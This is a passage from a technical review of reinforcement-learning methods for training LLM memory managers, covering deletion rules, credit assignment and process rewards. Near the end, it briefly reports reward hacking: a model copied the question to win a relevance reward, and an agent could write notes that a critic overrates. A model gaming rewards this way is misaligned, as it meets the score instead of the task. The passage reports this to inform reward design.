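Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the bank itself. They generated conversations together with the correct memory operations, so a program can compare the bank after each session with the bank that should have resulted. It pairs entries with similar meanings and checks whether the manager's version contains the required keywords. It then computes precision, the share of the manager's changes that are right, and recall, the share of the required changes that it made. The main part of the reward combines the two:

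r = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the manager should have added Scout as a new entry but wrote him over Buddy instead. The bank then has one changed entry where the correct bank has two entries, Buddy under the old identifier and Scout under a new one. The text about Scout matches, so precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and the reward 0.67. However, the program ignores matches that come from an update the manager should not have made, so the reward is 0. This penalty is immediate and applies even if no question ever mentions Buddy.

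The ablations don't test that rule separately, so its effect is unknown. The method also requires a correct version of the bank for every session, which Zhang and colleagues could produce only because they generated the conversations themselves.

### Why deletion is harder to undo

An agent can later correct a false entry or delete a useless one. A wrong deletion is harder to notice, because the agent no longer has the entry and can't observe whether it would have helped with an answer.

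Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, worked out when an agent should take this risk. They measure how useful an entry m is for a question q as follows:

U(m, q) = P(m is retrieved for q) · [expected score with m in view − expected score without it]

If the search step never retrieves an entry, the first factor is 0, so the product is 0 too, however much the entry would have helped. An agent that relies on past results can't tell such an entry from a useless one. On LongMemEval, the search step never retrieved 61 of the 113 entries needed to answer the questions.

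To test these entries too, Behnam and Wang reserved some of the six places in the model's context for entries chosen at random. The difference between the average scores with and without an entry then gives an estimate Û of its usefulness, with a standard error σ. Their rule is to delete only if:

Û < z\*(λ) · σ

Here λ is H / τ, where H is the number of future questions for which the entry could matter, and τ is the number of questions until the agent next reconsiders what to keep. Mistakenly deleting an entry can cause harm over all H questions, but the mistake of keeping it lasts only for τ questions. The two expected losses are equal at the threshold z\*, which is 0 when λ is 1 and becomes more negative as λ grows.

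For λ = 10, the threshold is about −0.90. If the standard error is 0.10, the agent deletes an entry with an estimate of −0.15 but keeps one with an estimate of −0.05. If it has no evidence about an entry, the standard error is infinite, so it keeps the entry.

Behnam and Wang tested the rule on LongMemEval with λ = 10. In the versions without random places in the context, they instead estimated usefulness by randomly removing entries from the bank.

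| Version | Needed entries deleted | Needed entries per 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Random places and abstention | 6 | 5.2 |
| Random places only | 27 | 9.0 |
| Abstention only | 15 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 35 | 11.7 |

Part of the improvement comes from deleting less. Judging from the figures, the agent made about 115 deletions with the full method and about 300 without abstention. The deletions with the full method were also better chosen, since a smaller share of them removed something necessary.

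The estimate nevertheless failed as a guide to what to keep. Behnam and Wang measured how well it separated needed entries from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On LoCoMo, it scored 0.784 when they estimated usefulness for one question, but only 0.581 when they pooled all the questions. An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows the next question, so it cannot use the more accurate, question-specific estimate.

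Combining the estimates in other ways did not solve this. Of 109 needed entries on LoCoMo, 77 mattered for only one question in 30, so averaging makes them look almost useless. Taking each entry's highest score gives nearly every entry a positive value, so the agent deletes almost nothing. On new questions, no combination correlated above 0.10 with how much an entry helped, and none did better than keeping everything. Behnam and Wang therefore offer their method as a way to measure an entry's usefulness for a given question, not as a policy for deletion.

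In the tests, simpler rules that don't estimate usefulness picked needed entries for deletion at no more than 0.11 times the rate expected by chance, compared with 0.68 times for the new method. None of these experiments involved a manager trained with reinforcement learning, but such a manager faces the same difficulty because it also has to delete entries before it sees later questions.

### Should managers be able to delete?

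The simplest way to prevent wrong deletions is to remove the DELETE operation, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their 8-billion-parameter manager scored 75.13 on LoCoMo after training, up from 71.04 before, so a memory bank can work well without DELETE. They did not train a version with DELETE for comparison.

An agent without DELETE can still erase information with UPDATE. In some of the generated conversations in DeltaMem's training data, the correct update removes part of an entry. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026), a study of conversation memory, suggests that updates are still worth having. It left out DELETE, citing earlier findings that such systems generally don't need it, and used HaluMem to test the effect of UPDATE and NOOP. With these operations, the entries were less precise, probably because some updates changed them wrongly, but the bank covered more of the required facts and answers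 were more accurate.

An agent that only adds entries can accumulate contradictory facts. Behnam and Wang found this in version 2.0.18 of Mem0, where all 11,651 memory operations were additions. An agent may also fail to find entries it has kept. The search step never retrieved 28.4% of the entries needed to answer the questions. To recover half of these, it would have had to return 138 entries at a time from a bank of about 291.

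Some facts do need to be deleted, or at least no longer treated as current. Mullick and Tüzün tested this with 40 questions about plans and other facts that a user had explicitly withdrawn. Memory-R1's design, again with the prompted GPT-4.1-mini, led to only one correct answer. The manager had no way to record that the user had canceled a plan. It could delete the plan, which would have left no trace of the cancellation, or keep it, which made the plan look current.

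More careful instructions can reduce the risk without banning deletion. *Memory-R2* (2026), a successor to Memory-R1, tells its manager to delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false or invalid, "not merely outdated". UNI-MEM's instructions reserve UPDATE for explicit corrections and require a new entry for a different event. Its manager must also search the bank and see the results before changing anything. Buddy's entries should survive under either set of rules, because adopting Scout makes nothing about Buddy false.

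As in the *MoM* proposal, a system can also mark an old entry as inactive instead of deleting it. Mullick and Tüzün's system does this when a new fact has the same subject and attribute as an old one, such as where a person lives. "Moved to London" makes "lives in Istanbul" inactive, but "thinking about moving to London" does not. On 40 questions about withdrawn facts, the system detected only 19 of the withdrawals and answered 15 questions correctly.

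These rules can also deactivate the wrong entry. On 70 questions about updated facts from BEAM, a separate benchmark, the system answered 33 correctly with the rules and 43 without them. The two versions differed on 12 questions, and in 10 of them the rules had treated separate facts as competing values and deactivated the current one. A rule that allowed only one value for "Andrew's dog" would make the same mistake with Buddy. But deactivated entries stay in storage, so the system could restore Buddy if Andrew mentioned him again.

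## Why does a reward for correct answers leave these faults in place?

Some memory faults rarely change the answer, so a reward for correct answers rarely penalizes them. GRU-Mem's needless updates are probably an example, since they became common when its training had no separate reward for the update decision. Other faults do cause wrong answers, but a single reward at the end doesn't show which step caused the error, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Several researchers have tested whether agents keep better notes when each step gets credit for its own effect.

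### Four attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question about Sachin Warrier's employer. Each time, it reads a chunk that places the headquarters of TCS in Mumbai, then a chunk with nothing useful, then a chunk that names TCS as the employer. Only the first attempt succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Every step in the first attempt then has an advantage of +0.75, and every step in the others has an advantage of −0.25.

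| Attempt | Headquarters chunk | Useless chunk | Employer chunk | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | Records Mumbai | Adds a pizza chain | Records the employer | +0.75 |
| 2, wrong | Records Mumbai | Leaves the notes alone | Misses the employer | −0.25 |
| 3, wrong | Records Mumbai | Drops Mumbai | Records the employer | −0.25 |
| 4, wrong | Ignores Mumbai | Leaves the notes alone | Records the employer | −0.25 |

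Training makes the model more likely to add the pizza chain to its notes, because it did so in the attempt that succeeded. Training also makes the model less likely to leave its notes unchanged when it reads the useless chunk, as it correctly did in attempts 2 and 4. The model correctly recorded Mumbai in three attempts, but two of them failed for other reasons, so the advantages for recording it add up to only +0.25.

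Some of these accidents average out over many groups. Attempts that drop Mumbai nearly always fail, so training eventually discourages that mistake. But as long as the notes have room, attempts that add a pizza chain fail hardly more often than others, so training discourages clutter only weakly, however long it lasts.

If the first attempt had also failed, the model would have learned nothing from the tied rewards, although three attempts recorded Mumbai and one did not. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, found such ties in nearly half of their groups, even though they scored each attempt on a quiz of up to 24 questions, which should produce fewer ties than a single right-or-wrong answer.

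### More steps, more noise

Jia and colleagues estimate how much harder learning becomes as more memory operations share one reward. They treat the reward R as a sum of separate contributions from K operations:

R = c(0) + c(1) + c(2) + … + c(K)

Here c(0) is a constant and c(i) is the contribution of operation i. Training weights every operation by R − b, where b is a baseline such as the group's average. For operation i, only c(i) is useful information, and the other contributions are noise. If each contribution has the same variance and none is correlated with another, the variance of R is K times that of a single contribution. The ratio of signal to noise is then:

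|average of c(i)| / √(variance of R − b), which is proportional to 1/√K

Averaging over n attempts reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the number of attempts needed for a given precision grows in proportion to K, the number of memory decisions per attempt. The agent makes about 37 of these decisions per attempt, so by this estimate it needs about 37 times as many attempts as an agent that makes one.

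The same estimate may explain why training on short documents helps. In the first stage of MemAgent's training, seven outputs share each reward. On its longest test documents, about 700 outputs would share each reward, so training on those documents directly would take about 100 times as many attempts, and each attempt would be far longer.

The assumptions are strong, and Jia and colleagues present the result only as a rough guide. Contributions to a memory don't simply add up, because recording Mumbai doesn't help if a later step drops it, and no step can keep it unless an earlier one recorded it. The decisions are also unlikely to have equal variance, since about 30 of the 37 leave the memory bank unchanged.

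The difference in the paper's experiments was much larger than the formula predicts. Training with only the quiz score took 28,000 attempts to achieve 6% of the full method's final improvement. The full method passed that level after about 120 attempts.

### Good steps in failed attempts

The worked example assumes that successful attempts contain bad steps and failed attempts contain good ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *VimRAG* on agents that search a collection of text, images and video and keep notes on what they find. They divided the steps of finished attempts into those that found evidence and those that were irrelevant or repeated an earlier search. They then removed one type and had a separate model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, answer from what remained.

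Successful attempts often contained useless steps, and some failed attempts contained the evidence they needed. When the researchers removed the useless steps from those failed attempts, many of the answers became correct, so the useless steps had apparently impaired the agent's reasoning. When they removed the evidence from successful attempts, some answers stayed correct because the model already knew them from its earlier training. For those answers, an outcome reward reinforces the notes even though the answer did not depend on them.

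The test shows that the outcome reward often labels individual steps wrongly, but not that the wrong labels cause faults in the trained agent. Qwen3-VL-Plus also replaced the model that produced the original answers, so part of the recovery may come from the change of model.

Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in memory banks built from LoCoMo conversations. The search step never retrieved 74.6% of the entries, either for a question or when the manager was deciding what to merge. Deleting all of them changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting the 7.2% of entries that the answers cited lowered it by 12.4 points. When the whole attempt gets a single reward, writing an entry that is never retrieved gets the same credit as writing one that supports an answer.

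A simple fix is to stop rewarding or penalizing steps that don't deserve it. In VimRAG, each step records which earlier steps it builds on, so a program can trace the answer back to its sources. When an attempt succeeds, training masks (ignores) the steps that are not on this path. When an attempt fails, training masks the steps that found labeled evidence, so that the model isn't discouraged from repeating them. The model learned faster and more steadily with these masks than without them. This comparison isolates the combined effect of the masks, but it consists of training curves and doesn't separate the two kinds.

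Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, use masks for coding agents. Their agent works in a window of about 32,000 tokens and can call a tool that replaces any range of its earlier steps with a summary. When an attempt fixes the software problem, training ignores a compression if:

- the agent waited until its window was nearly full;
- the summary removes too much or too little of the text (the rules for cleaning the example data set the limits at 80% and 20%);
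- the range is too short to be worth compressing;
- the summary leaves out steps in the range or includes material from outside it.

A mask stops a successful fix from reinforcing the compression but doesn't punish it. In a failed attempt, training normally discourages every step. If the agent exceeded the length limit without ever using the tool, however, training penalizes only the steps where the window was nearly full and the agent did not compress.

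Reinforcement learning with these masks raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 58.8% to 60.2% for a model with 30 billion parameters and from 41.6% to 43.4% for one with 4 billion. The models solved seven and nine more problems, respectively. The method also beat ordinary GRPO at both sizes. However, Gao and colleagues not only added masks but also averaged the training signal so that long attempts would not count for more than short ones. Because they made both changes at once, the result fits the credit explanation but doesn't establish it.

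The rules can also be wrong. A 10,000-token log with one relevant error message should shrink by far more than 80%, so a rule that caps the reduction at 80% would withhold credit from a good summary.

### Does better credit lead to better notes?

The overwrite agent for web tasks improved when it was given better example notes to learn from, which suggested that learning was a larger obstacle than memory space. Three other projects changed how credit was assigned instead of changing the examples.

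Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model to manage a memory bank for conversations. The manager can write a new entry, merge a new version into an existing entry, or do nothing, but it cannot delete entries. The system also stores every turn of the conversation word for word. After each session, a fixed model answers the same quiz from the memory bank of each of the eight attempts in a group.

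Many of the quiz questions depend on one particular turn of the conversation. When the fixed model answers such a question, it lists the entries it used. A program then removes the cited entry, searches the bank again and has the model answer once more. The entry gets credit as follows:

| What happened | Credit |
|---|---|
| The search never retrieved the entry | 0 |
| The search retrieved it for a question answered correctly | 0.3 |
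| The correct answer also cited it | 0.6 |
| Removing it made the correct answer wrong | 1 |
| Removing it made a wrong answer right | −1 |

The credit passes to the operations that built the entry. Training also uses a critic, a smaller model that predicts how useful an operation will be. The critic matters mostly for decisions to do nothing, which create no entry to test.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after different kinds of training. The training in the third row uses the critic and gives credit for retrieval and citation, but doesn't use the results of removing entries.

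| Training | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Quiz score as the only reward | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Plus critic and credit for retrieval and citation | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Plus the removal test | 77.5 | 79.0 |

The quiz score alone added only 0.9 points on LoCoMo to what the model had learned from examples. The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the removal test. To check that larger rewards were not responsible, Jia and colleagues shuffled the test's results. The score was then 70.5, almost the same as without the test, so the model benefited from learning which entries mattered. Using only the positive results gave 75.9 and using only the negative ones gave 71.8, so identifying necessary entries helped more than identifying misleading ones.

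This experiment shows that poor credit limited the manager's performance, but it provides less evidence about particular faults. The manager could not delete anything, so the experiment doesn't cover wrong deletion, and Jia and colleagues measured accuracy rather than counting lost or useless entries. The credit also only approximates each operation's real effect. They measured that effect for a sample of 300 operations by replaying the rest of the attempt, and its rank correlation with the credit was 0.72.

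*Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) tested credit assignment in a memory that the model overwrites as it reads. Qwen3-8B reads a scientific paper in chunks of 1,024 tokens and rewrites its notes after each chunk, keeping them to at most 256 tokens. A fixed model, Qwen3-14B, then uses the notes and the current chunk to list the paper's methods, tasks, datasets and measures, and the relations between them.

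Let F(t, j) be the fixed model's score on chunk j when it has the notes from step t. The researchers measure the value of a rewrite by comparing the new notes with the old ones on the current chunk and all later ones:

gain(t) = [F(t, t) − F(t−1, t)] + [F(t, t+1) − F(t−1, t+1)] + … + [F(t, N) − F(t−1, N)]

Suppose three chunks remain and the old notes would lead to a score of 0.5 on each, while the new notes lead to scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The rewrite's gain is −0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.2. It made room for information that helps only later, as an agent must do with latent evidence. Each rewrite also gets credit for the gains of later rewrites, because those rewrites build on its notes.

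Tang and colleagues compared this full credit with three alternatives. The first gave each rewrite the sum of the actual scores from that step on, including what the old notes would have earned anyway. The second counted only the gain on the current chunk, so the rewrite in the example would get −0.1. The third used only the final score for the whole document.

Only the full credit consistently beat using no memory on both parts of the task. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

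| Notes | Grouping mentions, F1 | Finding relations, F1 | Average length of notes, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 18.0 | – |
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 15.5 | 202 |
| After training with full credit | 51.3 | 26.5 | 43 |

The untrained model's notes were worse than none. After training, its notes were almost 80% shorter, although nothing in the reward favored short notes. A reward that measures what each rewrite adds can therefore reduce clutter without a length penalty.

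The most informative comparison is between the full credit and the total of the actual scores, because both used the same labels and the same fixed model. Tang and colleagues prove that both push the model in the same direction on average. The full credit also subtracts what the old notes would have earned, which only removes noise. The version trained on the total received a score at every chunk and still did not consistently beat having no memory, so frequent feedback is not enough if it doesn't separate a step's effect from what came before. The version trained only on the final score is a weaker comparison because it also used different labels.

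How the subtraction produced such a large improvement is less clear. In the untrained model, it reduced the variance of the training signal by 24.9% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%). That has about the same effect as adding a third more data, which seems too little to explain the result. The reduction may grow during training or interact with the method's rescaling of advantages, which the proof doesn't cover. The choice of baseline also mattered. When Tang and colleagues compared eight attempts with one another instead of using a running average for each position in the document, the first score in the table fell from 51.3 to 45.5. Their error bars include variation across repeated tests but not across repeated training runs.

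*Memory-R2*, the successor to Memory-R1, addresses a different source of noise. Two attempts at a long conversation may have very different memory banks by session 20. If one of them lost an important entry in session 3, it may score worse even if it handles session 20 better. The training method picks some sessions at random, restores the memory bank that one attempt had just before each of them, and runs each session several times from there. It compares the reruns of a session only with each other, because they all start from the same bank, and combines this with the usual comparison of whole attempts.

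The ablation directly measures a memory fault by calculating how much of the evidence needed for the questions was missing from the final memory bank.

| Training | F1 on LoCoMo | Needed evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns and whole attempts | 49.67 | 6.72% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.62 | 10.20% |
| Reruns, but full-length conversations from the start | 24.12 | 46.50% |

Better credit assignment reduced the missing evidence by about a third. However, the reruns also gave the model more practice, and the full method links each question to the session that contains its evidence, so the reruns may not account for the whole difference. The measure also combines facts the agent never recorded with facts it recorded and later lost.

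The reward for rerunning a session covers only questions about that session. A rerun that deletes a needed entry from an earlier session usually loses no reward, so the method has little direct effect on wrong deletions.

The last row shows a much larger effect. The full method trains on 8 sessions first, then 16, then 32. When training used 32 sessions from the start, the F1 score on validation questions peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.27, and the share of missing evidence eventually passed 70%. Long conversations make credit assignment harder, as the variance argument predicts. But early mistakes also damage the bank that every later session depends on, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

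### Hy-Memory: a reward for each kind of mistake

Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, start from a list of ways in which a model can write bad notes. Their model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It learned to write memories for three existing systems, Mem0, MemOS and Hy-Memory. A language model generated questions about each chunk of conversation, which is about ten turns long, to test for eight kinds of mistake:

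| Topic of the question | What the notes should do |
|---|---|
| Specific details | Keep exact names, numbers, versions and file paths |
| Meaning | Preserve negation and scope |
| Plain facts | Keep facts that the user stated directly |
| Minor topics | Keep a small detail beside a dominant subject |
| Changes | Record both the new state and the one it replaced |
| Irrelevant text | Leave out greetings, vague praise and generic advice |
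| Content | State the fact itself, not that someone discussed it |
| Casual remarks | Keep lasting personal facts even if the user mentioned them informally |

Most of these questions test recall, and a fixed model should be able to answer them from the memory bank. Others are traps about text that the bank should not contain. For example, if the writer saved an assistant's generic encouragement, the search may retrieve it, making the answer wrong. A writer that saves everything therefore does well on recall but fails the traps.

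Other questions depend on several chunks. For these, a judge model decides how much of each chunk's evidence appears in the answer, so one question can give different rewards to different chunks. A penalty applies if the bank grows too much relative to the length of the chunk. The total for chunk t is:

s(t) = recall(t) + 2 · evidence(t) − 0.3 · growth(t)

Suppose the notes pass two of three recall questions and one trap, so recall(t) is 0.75. The answers to the questions on several chunks recover half of this chunk's evidence, so evidence(t) is 0.5. The growth penalty rises slowly at first, so if growth is halfway between the amount that brings no penalty and the amount that brings the full penalty, growth(t) is about 0.18. The total is 0.75 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.70. The advantage compares this total with the totals of the other seven attempts at the same chunk, so one attempt can get credit for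 chunk 2 and a penalty for chunk 4.

Fei and colleagues tested the writer in four memory systems, including EverMemOS, which they had not used in training. In each system, they changed only the model that writes the notes.

| Memory system | Same model before memory training | Hy-Memory-30B-A3B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 40.20 | 54.02 | 53.43 |
| Hy-Memory | 50.39 | 60.55 | 60.53 |
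| MemOS | 49.05 | 50.51 | 50.50 |
| EverMemOS | 50.98 | 56.89 | 54.04 |
| Average | 47.66 | 55.49 | 54.62 |

A small model with this training can write notes that are about as useful as those of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger general model. Most of the 0.87-point difference comes from EverMemOS. The scores are nearly equal on two of the other systems, and the tests used only a fifth of each benchmark.

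Fei and colleagues report no ablations of the traps, the growth penalty, the credit for evidence or the comparison by chunk, so the results don't show which rewards mattered. They also don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the model first learned from a larger teacher model that corrected its outputs token by token. The improvement over the starting model is consistent with the credit explanation, but also with several others.

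The design also has two weaknesses that other projects tried to fix. All eight attempts start from the same memory bank, but after the first chunk each continues from its own, so later comparisons are between attempts with different memories, the problem *Memory-R2* addresses. If the agent records a fact at chunk 2 and wrongly deletes it at chunk 4, the evidence score for chunk 2 falls, so most of the blame goes to the step that recorded the fact, as in Fine-Mem and UNI-MEM.

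### The price of rewarding steps

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as a single memory update. It can assign credit more accurately, but it requires an automatic way to check whether the step was good.

The method of Tang and colleagues needs correct answers for each chunk, which they could derive from existing labels on scientific papers. It must also test each version of the notes on all later chunks, which takes about N²/2 readings by the fixed model for N chunks. They estimate that the method uses half as much computation as GRPO with eight attempts at the average training length of about 6,300 tokens, but more than GRPO above 16,000 tokens. A 700-chunk document would need about 245,000 readings for a single attempt.

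Generated questions need no human labels, but they require many calls to other models. Jia and colleagues made 1.6 million calls for three training runs on LoCoMo, which cost about $1,100. Their LongMemEval experiment cost $6,500. They rejected nearly half of the 41,000 model-generated questions for LoCoMo, mainly to ensure that each depended on a single turn of the conversation. Without this filtering, removing an entry often has no effect, because another entry contains the same fact. Even with it, 32% of removals left the answer correct, mostly because of such duplicates.

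The judges that score answers also make mistakes. In a pilot test by Fei and colleagues, faithful paraphrases of correct answers averaged 0.90 when they should have received full credit. Fei and colleagues had not yet compared a random sample of their questions and scores with human judgments. Jia and colleagues checked their judge on 200 questions, and its scores matched human judgments on 97.5% of them.

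A model can also exploit each new reward. Han and colleagues trained a model to write notes related to the question, and it learned to copy the question. Fei and colleagues warn that a reward for recall alone would favor saving everything. They measure memory growth in tokens because the model could get around a penalty on the number of entries by writing longer ones. They also count each attempt once per chunk, however many times it calls the language model, because an attempt could otherwise shift the group's average by making more calls.

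A critic adds another risk, because the agent may learn to write notes that the critic overrates. Jia and colleagues limit this risk by reducing the critic's share of the total reward to 1.8% over the course of training. Before using a critic, they also delete the entries it rates highest and check that accuracy falls. One earlier critic ranked operations much as the labels did but failed this check, so its ratings did not reflect how useful the entries were. In adversarial tests, the final critic approved 3.2% of bad operations, compared with 11.4% for a version that shared its underlying model with the memory manager.

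Step rewards don't remove every bad habit, either. ReMemR1's training included them, and the agent still searched its notes for the president of the United States. Step rewards can also fail unnoticed. At one point in the Hy-Memory project, the program could not match scores to chunks, so it gave every chunk the same score. Training appeared to work normally, but the model was again learning from one reward shared by all its steps.

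## Do the notes take whatever form the answer score rewards?

When only the final answer earns a reward, nothing directly controls the form of the notes. The agent could learn a few fixed habits, write notes that help with only one kind of question, or write notes that only its own reader can use well. These are separate possibilities, and a change in the answer score doesn't confirm or rule out any of them.

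| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The agent comes to use fewer kinds of memory operation | Counts of each operation during training, and worse results on tasks that need the ones it dropped |
| Notes become useful only for the question or task in training | Tests of the notes on other questions or tasks, before and after training |
| Writer and reader adapt to each other | Trained and untrained writers, each paired with trained and untrained readers |

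### A changing mix of operations

*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter model a memory bank with create, read, update and delete operations. The agent also has a scratchpad, a summary that it rewrites as it goes and sees at every step. For question answering, training used up to ten multi-hop questions at a time, with the evidence scattered among 200 documents. The reward depended only on the answers.

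Early in training, the agent relied heavily on reads and did little to maintain the memory bank. Reads then fell sharply, while creates, updates and deletes all rose. The trained agent averaged 58.8 on question answering and web tasks, compared with 50.3 without reinforcement learning. Its behavior did not narrow, since it went from one dominant operation to regular use of several.

The fall in AtomMem's reads probably means that the agent learned to change its search query less often, not that it stopped consulting its memory. A read sets the query, and the agent's instructions imply that the query stays in force until the agent changes it. In an efficiency test, the system searched the memory bank as often as it called the model, 10.9 times per task. The instructions also warn against changing the query repeatedly and tell the agent to delete duplicates, so the reward may not be the only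 cause of these trends.

Huo and colleagues disabled the operations one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the scores on three sets of multi-hop questions.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 77.8 | 67.5 | 55.1 |
| No updates | 71.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 |
| No deletes | 76.5 | 67.3 | 54.2 |

Updates were much rarer than creates, but without them scores fell by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Without deletion, scores fell by at most 1.3 points. Huo and colleagues note that the facts in these tasks accumulate without contradicting one another, so there is little need to remove any. If an agent lost the ability to delete, its score on this test would therefore barely drop.

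They then retrained the agent with room for only 20 entries and discarded any beyond that. Updates and deletes rose and creates fell, as one would expect from an agent adapting to a small memory. But the new instructions also encouraged deletion, so the change can't be attributed to the cap alone.

Reads fell almost to zero in this run and recovered only slightly near the end. Huo and colleagues suggest that the full bank discarded so many useful entries early in training that searching it seemed pointless. The agent later learned to keep useful entries but still rarely searched for them. This looks more like a collapse, because the habit continued after its likely cause was gone. It is unclear whether this did any harm, since the agent still had its scratchpad and Huo and colleagues give no accuracy for this run.

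### Habits that depend on the task

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained by the same method on different tasks developed different habits. Their 7-billion-parameter agent retrieves lessons from its earlier attempts and, before acting, rewrites them to fit the current situation or rejects them.

The agent cut its retrievals to two or three per task on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it kept retrieving often but rejected 56.0% of what it found, compared with 8.7% on ALFWorld.

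A small part of the reward, about 0.03 compared with 10 for success, favored retrieving between one and five times per task. It could still affect training when all the attempts in a group succeeded or all failed, and it may explain why the agent settled on two or three retrievals in ALFWorld. It doesn't explain the difference between the two settings, because the same rule applied in both.

Retrieving less can be sensible if the agent no longer needs the lessons. With its memory switched off after training, the agent still succeeded in 83.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.2% and 75.6% with memory. An agent trained without memory succeeded in only 76.4% and 66.1%, so the model itself had apparently learned most of what the memory provided.

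Another test gives more reason for concern. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 cases and used a language model to change a detail in each so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied. The table shows what the trained agent did with the lesson before and after the change.

| Agent's response | ALFWorld, lesson applies | ALFWorld, lesson no longer applies | WebShop, lesson applies | WebShop, lesson no longer applies |
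|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 46.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adapted it | 53.4% | 56.3% | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 0.6% | 6.4% | 72.1% | 78.8% |

The change made rejection more likely in both settings, but only by six or seven percentage points. The agent mostly kept to its usual habits of accepting lessons in ALFWorld and rejecting them in WebShop, which suited each task on average. Some of the adapted lessons may have fitted the altered situation, but the 37.3% that the agent left unchanged did not.

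### When an agent cannot change its format

The strongest evidence of rigid habits comes from coding agents. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to use ordinary files as memory. The agents' tasks were making a series of related purchases, repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models.

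When the context window fills up or a shopping session ends, the program prompts the agent to save a "continuation" file of at most 8,192 bytes. It then clears the conversation, and the agent can read the file to resume. The agent can also create any other files. Training rewards task performance and applies small penalties for invalid actions, but gives no credit for good notes.

Under these conditions, the smaller model learned to use files more. It voluntarily stored a fact, retrieved it later and used it in 8.0% of attempts in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. Its average success rate rose from 17.4% before training to 54.4%.

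Luo and colleagues then restricted the trained agent to the continuation file, without training it further. Its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to 0%.

The score counts each of the six purchases separately, and the agent failed to complete even the first, which requires nothing from memory, so lost information can't explain this result. Luo and colleagues report that the agent kept trying to write other files. In the shopping attempt they print, the agent saves a note just before buying the first item, so the restricted agent may have got stuck at that step.

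The model could have learned to work with one file, since a second agent, trained under the restriction from the start, put everything in the continuation file and averaged 41.8% over the four task types. But the restricted agent outperformed this second agent on the three types other than shopping, so its rigid habit was disastrous only on shopping tasks.

Luo and colleagues also trained the same model with AgeMem, an earlier system that has six memory tools in place of file commands. With the task reward alone, the agent tried these tools 53 times in about 262,000 responses. It made 45 of these attempts in the first quarter of training, 6 in the second, and one in each of the last two. Nearly all the attempts had the wrong format, so they had no effect and earned no reward.

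This hurt performance on the research tasks, where the agent needed one of the tools to shorten its own context. In 33 of 128 test tasks, it failed to shorten its context before the attempt ended. It answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, down from 36.7% before training.

AgeMem's original training method introduces the tools in stages and adds other rewards to the task reward. When Luo and colleagues used it, the agent stored, retrieved and used facts in 14.1% of attempts, and its average success rate rose from 25.3% to 38.7%. The tools were therefore useful, but the task reward alone had not taught the agent to use them. The original method also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The agent trained on the task reward alone also failed to learn a skill rather than losing one, since it had hardly ever used the tools correctly.

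### Notes for one question

MemAgent receives the question before it starts to read, so it selects its notes for that question. In the *Big Stone Gap* example, a reader could also learn from the notes who produced the film, because the agent happened to copy that detail. The notes would be useless for a question about most of the other articles in the document.

Agents that see the question select notes for it mainly because of their design. An untrained model with the same instructions also does this, so measuring the effect of training would require comparing the two. The agent in Mem-α, by Wang and colleagues, cannot tailor its notes to a particular question because it writes them without seeing the questions, but it can still learn to favor the kinds of facts usually needed to answer the training questions.

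Summarization is a partial test, because MemAgent was trained only on questions with short answers. Yu and colleagues tested it on government reports (GovReport) and meeting transcripts (QMSum). The scores measure how much of the wording in a human-written summary also appears in the model's summary.

| Model | GovReport | QMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.04 | 29.09 |
| MemAgent-14B | 21.80 | 31.39 |
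| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.26 | 28.99 |
| MemAgent-7B | 19.34 | 31.27 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned general memory skills instead of skills specific to question answering. The results do count against the idea that its notes are good only for short factual answers. The support for a general skill is weaker, for several reasons:

- The smaller agent hardly improved on GovReport.
- QMSum asks for a summary of what a meeting said about a particular question, so it resembles the training task.
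- The comparison is with plain Qwen models, not with untrained models that use the same note-taking procedure, so the gains may come from the procedure.
- The score measures only recall, so a longer summary can score higher without being better. On GovReport, the larger agent's score for single words rose by 6.0 points, but its score for two-word phrases rose by only 1.1.

Before it started reading, the agent was also told what kind of summary to write. The test therefore measures how well the procedure works on a new task, but not whether notes written for one purpose can serve another.

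In a more direct comparison of notes before and after training, Tang and colleagues trained a writer on scientific papers and then used it on website privacy policies, with the same fixed reader in both cases. Training raised the two F1 scores by 13.5 and 11.0 points on the papers, but by only 0.8 and 1.6 points on the privacy policies, to 39.2 and 22.9. Almost all of the benefit was specific to the papers, but the notes on the privacy policies were still about 30% shorter than before training. The writer's brevity therefore carried over better than its skill at choosing what to include.

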